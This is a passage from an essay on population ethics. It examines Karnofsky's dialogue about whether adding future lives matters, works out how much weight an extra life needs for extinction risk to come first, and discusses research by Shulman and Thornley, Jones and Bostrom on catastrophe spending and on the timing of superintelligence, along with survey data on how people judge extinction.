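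It also makes the value of a new life depend on people who have no connection to it. How much a happy child born in 2100 adds to the world might depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt, or on whether another galaxy is already full of happy people. NUH could count only people alive at the same time, but he would need to justify that limit.

### "I don't need to pick a theory"

NUH finally stops arguing on UH's terms. He says that in a philosophy seminar he would think UH was making a perfectly good case, but he feels he has been "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative". When he set out to give money away, he didn't sign up to help more people exist. He can prevent deaths and improve education, he argues, without a master theory, and almost everyone agrees that doing so is good.

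Karnofsky says some philosophers defend this position, and points readers to moral particularism. Particularists doubt that morality consists of general principles. They think a feature that counts in favor of one action may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it, so a good judge has to look at the whole case. NUH could say that the chance of another happy life matters a lot to a couple who want a child and very little to a foundation with a billion dollars.

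Feeling tricked can also be a reasonable response to a long argument. If UH's case depends on five independent steps and NUH is 90% sure of each, he should be only about 59% sure that all five are right. If he is more than 59% sure that the conclusion is wrong, it makes sense for him to suspect a mistake in one of the steps, even if he can't find it.

Even if NUH doesn't choose a theory, he still has to choose a budget, and if he spends nothing on the chance that future people will exist, he is treating that chance as worth very little. He is also relying on the kind of gut reaction that Karnofsky distrusted when he set out future-proof ethics, since people in the past felt just as sure that slaves didn't count. UH makes roughly this point in his last speech. He says he needs some position on who counts, and admits that he might be wrong and do no good at all, but adds that the same is true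 of NUH.

One reader suggested a way for NUH to take a position on future people without ranking every possible population. Population ethics could concern what people might reasonably hold against whoever created them. People could object if they regretted existing or if their creators could easily have given them better lives, but nobody could object to not being created. Parents already follow a similar rule, since they are free to have no children but owe a great deal to any they have.

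The reader added that existing people could treat the rest of the future like a large unused garden and discuss what to do with it. One person might want to fill it with as many happy people as possible, and others could want something else without making a moral mistake. This view suits NUH well, because he could hope for a long human future, and even pay for one, while denying that the people who would live in it have a claim on his money.

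### Writing both parts

Several of these replies would have improved the dialogue, which raises the question of whether Karnofsky's method gave him a good chance of finding them. He had described how he forms opinions five weeks earlier, in *Learning By Writing*. He recommends reading one to three prominent pieces on a topic, or on each side of it, and then writing down a bold answer long before one is qualified to have one. He defends that answer aggressively, then plays devil's advocate and lists its weaknesses. When he starts to feel uneasy about a position, he often tries arguing for the opposite one, even if nothing has yet convinced him that he was wrong. He says he learns more by noticing how he feels about the best case for each side than by trying to be even-handed from the start.

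Karnofsky's example is the claim that human life has steadily improved. He first wrote that it had, and that hunter-gatherers must have been worst off. He then reversed himself, writing that hunter-gatherers had got gender relations and mental health right in ways modern societies still haven't matched. He now thinks both versions are wrong. Arguing for the second led him to look for evidence he would otherwise have had little reason to seek, and he ended up with more detailed views on early violence and the treatment of women.

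In the dialogue on extra lives, Karnofsky often plays devil's advocate but never really switches sides. UH brings in the crowd of possible people, the climate example, Worlds A, B and C, the distant dystopia, the gamble on survival and the ancestors' rescuer. NUH contributes one thought experiment, the very repugnant conclusion. After the argument from the three worlds, NUH invites UH to "confuse me more", and UH gets the last word. Karnofsky acknowledges the imbalance and says that NUH will raise more sophisticated objections later. Readers could still be misled if they take NUH's silence at some point to mean that there was nothing to say.

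A writer who sets out to explain one side also chooses the weaker character's objections. Commenters on the post, who had no such plan, brought up Korsgaard and Thomas. In *Learning By Writing*, Karnofsky's last step is to collect criticism from other people once he has trouble finding faults himself, and he treats publishing a piece as a way to learn whether anyone else can find some.

### The objections that Karnofsky kept for later

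In the dialogue about days at the beach, Karnofsky had also promised that stronger objections would follow another couple of pieces defending UH. Cold Takes lists no further dialogue on ethics after the one on extra lives, and most of his later posts there are about AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had laid out the view partly so that he could argue against it later, but hadn't done so yet. He thought its weakest part might be sentientism, which counts anyone who can feel, however distant or different they are.

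He gave more of the missing argument in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. He said he had started another dialogue but might never publish it. He was "less than half" persuaded by what he and the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, called hardcore utilitarianism. He did not object to UH's principle that enough small benefits can outweigh anything, but he wanted to give up impartiality, the requirement to care equally about everyone.

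Karnofsky's main reason was that impartiality breaks down if the universe is infinite. A dollar given to charity might then help infinitely many people and harm infinitely many others. The gift looks terrible if these people are ordered with a thousand harmed for each one helped, but wonderful if the same people are reordered with a thousand helped for each one harmed. Someone who cares equally about everyone has no reason to prefer either order, and so can't say whether the gift did any good. Karnofsky argued that even a small chance of an infinite universe is enough to cause the problem.

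One can avoid the problem by caring about some people less. If each person in a line counts half as much as the one before, the weights 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to 1, and sums become possible again. But somebody has to decide who stands at the front. The version Karnofsky likes best, UDASSA, gives people more weight if a shorter computer program can pick them out. He admitted that the weights would depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, but thought this was still better than a system that never gives an answer.

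Wiblin wasn't ready to give up impartiality. He pointed out that nobody has fully explained why we can expect the future to resemble the past, yet we rightly go on expecting it. He suggested that impartial ethics might survive its paradoxes too. Karnofsky answered that nobody has a better idea than learning from the past, whereas an obvious alternative to a grand ethical system is to try to be a good person without one.

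This is a far more radical objection than any that NUH makes in the script. It applies to preventing deaths as much as to adding lives, because a strict utilitarian in an infinite universe couldn't say that a bednet does any good either. But it undermines UH's favorite device, the veil of ignorance, which gives everybody behind it an equal chance of being anyone. If some real people may count for less because of where they are, UH needs a further argument for counting possible people at full weight.

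Karnofsky also had a thought experiment that NUH could have used. An asteroid is about to destroy Cleveland, which would make no difference to the long-run future, and you can stop it for 35 cents. A hardcore utilitarian should apparently keep the 35 cents for a charity that might improve that future. Karnofsky thought most people who call themselves hardcore would balk at this, and that they seem consistent only because nobody designs thought experiments to trouble them. In the same interview he said that philosophical argument had made him care somewhat more about whether future generations get to exist, though the idea still didn't excite him much.

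He seems to have said little in public about impartial ethics since then. The topics listed for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, include nothing on utilitarianism or impartiality, and the questions listed for Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025) are mostly about progress and AI. He still hasn't published the written case for NUH that he promised in 2022.

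On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky instead imagined the voices as friends living in his head who want to get along, so they look for a deal that all of them can feel fairly good about. He tends to choose actions that are very good according to one moral view and not too bad according to the rest. In such a deal, NUH can get part of the budget without refuting UH.

A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site that overlaps with the Forum, thought the voices were also arguing about the wrong choice. Preventing early deaths spares parents and friends from grief, and lets people plan for old age with more confidence. Extra births have side effects too, such as more young people with new ideas. If a thought experiment leaves all this out, the reader warned, it may be "assuming away what may be the whole point". According to the commenter who warned against painting everything green, people often fail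 to bring such considerations back in because population ethics has theorems for the isolated question, but nothing comparable for deciding how much the answer should matter to a donor.

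## How much an extra life must count for extinction risk to come first

A donor can see how much the answer matters by finishing the sum with which UH opened the dialogue. UH's 1% chance of a future with 10^18 people comes to an expected 10^16 people. The donor can prevent 10,000 untimely deaths today, which UH considers a very ambitious target. Or the donor can cut the risk of extinction by "1% of 1% of 1% of 1%", which is 10^-8, or one chance in 100 million. That cut is worth

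10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8

expected extra lives, or 100 million.

UH tells the donor, as a reproach, that choosing the 10,000 means counting today's people more than 10,000 times as much as future ones. The same ratio gives the threshold for putting extinction risk first. If one extra life is worth w deaths prevented, the two options tie when 10^8 × w = 10,000, so w is 1/10,000. On these numbers, Beckstead was right that the case doesn't require an extra life to count as much as a death prevented. Even at a weight of 1/100, the cut in extinction risk is 100 times better than the alternative.

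Extinction would also kill the 8 billion people now alive. Let r be the cut in extinction risk, F the expected number of future people and D the number of deaths the donor could prevent instead. The options tie when

r × (8 billion + w × F) = D.

With UH's F of 10^16 and D of 10,000, the break-even weight depends on r as follows.

| Cut in extinction risk | Expected deaths prevented among the living | Expected extra lives | Break-even w |
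|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 | 12.5 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 100 million (UH's figure) | 80 | 100 million | about 1/10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 1 million | about 1/100 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 | about 1 |

Whether an extra life is *as good as* a death prevented matters only in the bottom row, where the donor's effect on extinction risk is tiny.

The break-even weight also depends on F. If only the 80 billion people of the next ten generations are at stake, UH's cut yields 800 expected extra lives, and the donor should prevent the 10,000 deaths even if w is 1. A high risk of extinction can have the same effect. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last about five more centuries, or 50 billion people at 10 billion per century. So UH's argument works only if the danger is temporary. With Bostrom's 10^46 people, the break-even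 weight falls to 10^-32, and the decision rests on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number. Many people distrust that kind of reasoning even when they can find no error in the arithmetic.

UH's argument from the 1% risk of dystopia would put w at 1/99 or more, if a horrible life is at least as bad as a premature death and good lives have value beyond making up for bad ones. The cut in extinction risk would then be worth about a million deaths prevented. On the same two assumptions, NUH would reach the break-even weight by accepting even a 1-in-10,000 chance of dystopia for the sake of the future lives.

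### Why a death may be worse than a life never begun

Most of the reasons for valuing an extra life less than a death prevented lower w by much less than a factor of 10,000. One such reason is grief, which the LessWrong reader thought Karnofsky had left out. If Ana's death would deprive five people close to her of the equivalent of ten good years each, saving her is worth 100 good years instead of 50, and w falls from 1 to 1/2.

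Broken plans are another reason, and they are the further harm that Chappell sees in death, though he thinks this harm must be limited. He imagines a society that grows children in artificial wombs, where some fetuses die painlessly almost as soon as they become conscious. If death were terrible in itself, apart from the future it takes away, the society should spend heavily to stop those brief lives from starting. Chappell doubts that preventing them could ever take priority over saving lives.

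He puts more weight on the difference between doing something for a person and making the world better. Saving Ana does both, because she already exists and has an interest in living, whereas creating Ben only adds a good life to the world. One reader proposed measuring the value of making the world better as a share of the total value of saving a life, which is the same as w. Chappell said he would be most comfortable with a share of around 0.5 and could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Even 0.2 is 2,000 times UH's break-even weight, and Chappell accepts that his view makes preventing extinction overwhelmingly important.

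The same reader thought the share should be close to 1. The reader compared using an instant artificial womb to give a woman the baby she wants with saving another woman's newborn from a painless death. If both mothers care equally and both children go on to have the same life, the outcomes look identical. Chappell agreed that there would be no difference in retrospect, but he thinks that when we decide, we have somewhat more reason to save the baby who already exists.

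A total utilitarian gets the reader's answer by adding up good years. Another reader described 100 people who live for 100 years, each year worth 10 units. In a second case, a treatment saves them from dying at 50 and gives them 50 more years. In a third, they die at 50 and 100 new people live for the next 50 years. Each history contains 100,000 units, and the reader judged all three morally identical. Chappell asked him to imagine being there in year 49, able either to save everyone or to let them die and start the replacements. It is hard to believe that the existing people have no claim to be saved. But a donor could agree with Chappell and still put extinction first, since the case gives no reason to think that one existing person outweighs 10,000 new ones.

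### If possible people count for nothing

If w is 0, as in NUH's opening position, UH's cut in extinction risk would have to be 125 times larger to match preventing the 10,000 deaths. The choice then depends on how large the risk is and how far spending can reduce it.

Karnofsky presents his own verdict as a choice about how to spend $1 billion, which would prevent 500,000 deaths at UH's price for bednets. If only people alive today count, spending the money on extinction risk has to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 16,000 to do as well. That means removing 1/160 of a 1% risk, or 1/1,600 of a 10% risk. This looks manageable if the risk is large and few people are working on it, which Karnofsky believes is true of advanced AI. He makes that case in his *Most Important Century* series, which argues that AI could transform the world within this century. He finds it more compelling than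 the case in the dialogue because it doesn't require unusual views about population ethics.

UH's arithmetic offers little support for spending only "a chunk" of the billion on existential risk, as Karnofsky would on the philosophical arguments alone. If w is above the break-even point, all the money should go to extinction risk until the best opportunities run out, and if w is below it, none should. Uncertainty about w doesn't do much to justify splitting the money either. Someone who is 90% confident that w is 0 and 10% confident that it is 1 has an average weight of 0.1, a thousand times what UH needs in his opening example.

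So Karnofsky must be choosing not to settle the matter with an average. He writes that as he thought about these arguments, he found some of UH's unusual views more compelling, but also became less convinced that an "other-centered" or "future-proof" ethics is worth pursuing. If he doubts the whole project, it makes more sense to give UH control of part of the budget than a vote on the value of w.

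### What the living should pay for their own survival

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, test the case for preventing catastrophes for the sake of people alive today, using the methods American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. These estimates imply that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

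They then propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. Americans alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of this, or $517 billion, so the package is worth buying for their sake alone.

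A donor can't just adopt this result, because the American government will pay millions of dollars to prevent a death and a charity can do it for thousands. Worldwide, Shulman and Thornley's package would prevent 5 million expected deaths at $80,000 each, 40 times UH's price for bednets. With the cut of 0.5 points that they consider a better estimate, the price is $16,000, or eight times as much as bednets. A donor who cares only about the living should therefore buy bednets, unless some parts of the package prevent deaths far more cheaply than the rest, which is possible. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of the AI work at up to $10 billion, and if that work alone achieved the 0.1-point cut, the price would fall to $2,000 a death, the same as for bednets.

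Nobody knows whether it would. Shulman and Thornley's defense of the 0.1 points is reasonable, but it rests on judgment. They ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The LessWrong reader complained that estimates of the lives saved by reducing existential risk have error bars "spanning many orders of magnitude". A donor also needs to know what the *next* million dollars would achieve, and an average over a $400 billion government program doesn't show that.

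Even a small weight on extra lives would change the comparison. At Shulman and Thornley's lower estimate, $1 billion spent on reducing catastrophe risk prevents 12,500 expected deaths, while the same amount spent on bednets prevents 500,000. If a tenth of the reduction in catastrophe risk comes from lower extinction risk, the first $1 billion also adds 2.5 billion expected extra lives on UH's estimate of the future. A w of about 1/5,000 is then enough for it to match bednets.

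The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only the risk from AI. If agencies value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person. In his model, a selfish population gives up some consumption to lower a one-time risk of extinction. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0% to 2% and how effectively spending reduced it. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he added a future population the size of the present one, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 15%.

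### Existing people and superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) shows that ignoring possible people can give those already alive a reason to risk extinction. NUH might assume that it only makes extinction less important. Bostrom asks when humanity should launch AI far more capable than people if only those already alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI might cure disease and aging. In his view, building it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

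In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and can expect about 1,400 more years, unless the launch kills everyone. If the chance of that is x, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the technology adds only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

Waiting can be better than launching at once, because safety research may lower the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% is about eight months if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and 2.6 years if it removes half. For a starting risk of 50%, the best delay at the 10% rate is 9.4 years. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favors moving quickly until the system exists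 and then pausing briefly before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The 97% depends heavily on setting w at 0. UH's 10^16 expected future people are 1.25 million for each person alive today. If w is 1/10,000, those 1.25 million count for as much as 125 deaths prevented, and if preventing a death gains 40 years, that is 5,000 years per living person. Never launching is then worth 5,040 years and a successful launch 6,400, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 21%. If w is 1, it falls to about 1 in 37,000. This assumes that superintelligence affects future people only through whether it causes extinction. If it also protected them from other dangers, the acceptable risk would be higher.

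Bostrom's earlier work started from the opposite assumption about who counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom recalls that in 2013 Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at no less than a hundred times a million lives. UH has the same numbers, a cut of 10^-8 and a benefit of 10^8 lives. Haggstrom calls the new paper's position abhorrent. He cares about future generations, and thinks most people would be appalled by a high risk of dying soon in exchange for a chance at a thousand-year life. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

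In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view. One critic replied that the choice of stance determines the result. The critic argued that if every earlier generation had reasoned this way, each would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

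Another commenter objected to a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The commenter pointed out that this seems to justify killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. Still, the trade resembles one that UH accepted, in which enough days at the beach outweigh a death. Here, enough extra centuries for the survivors outweigh billions of deaths. Someone who rejected UH's trade can reject this one too, without giving possible people any weight.

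### How people judge extinction

In the same discussion, Bostrom and his critic considered whether ordinary people care about humanity's future for its own sake. Bostrom said that governments act more as if they were benefiting current citizens than as if they were neutral between all possible people, and noted that they run up debts for later generations to pay. His critic was confident that politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died.

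In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published a study of this question, using samples from Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare a world with no catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80% of the population, and one where it kills everyone. Most people thought extinction should be prevented, but they saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% and 100% dead. The first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second 1.6 billion more, so someone who adds up lives and accepts UH's estimate of the future would rank the differences this way only if their w were below about 1 in 2 million.

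The participants probably had no such weight in mind. More of them judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, or described a case in which everyone was sterilized and nobody was killed. Most judged it uniquely bad when survival would have led to a utopia. The researchers concluded that people usually think first of the victims and their suffering, and think little about the people who would never be born.
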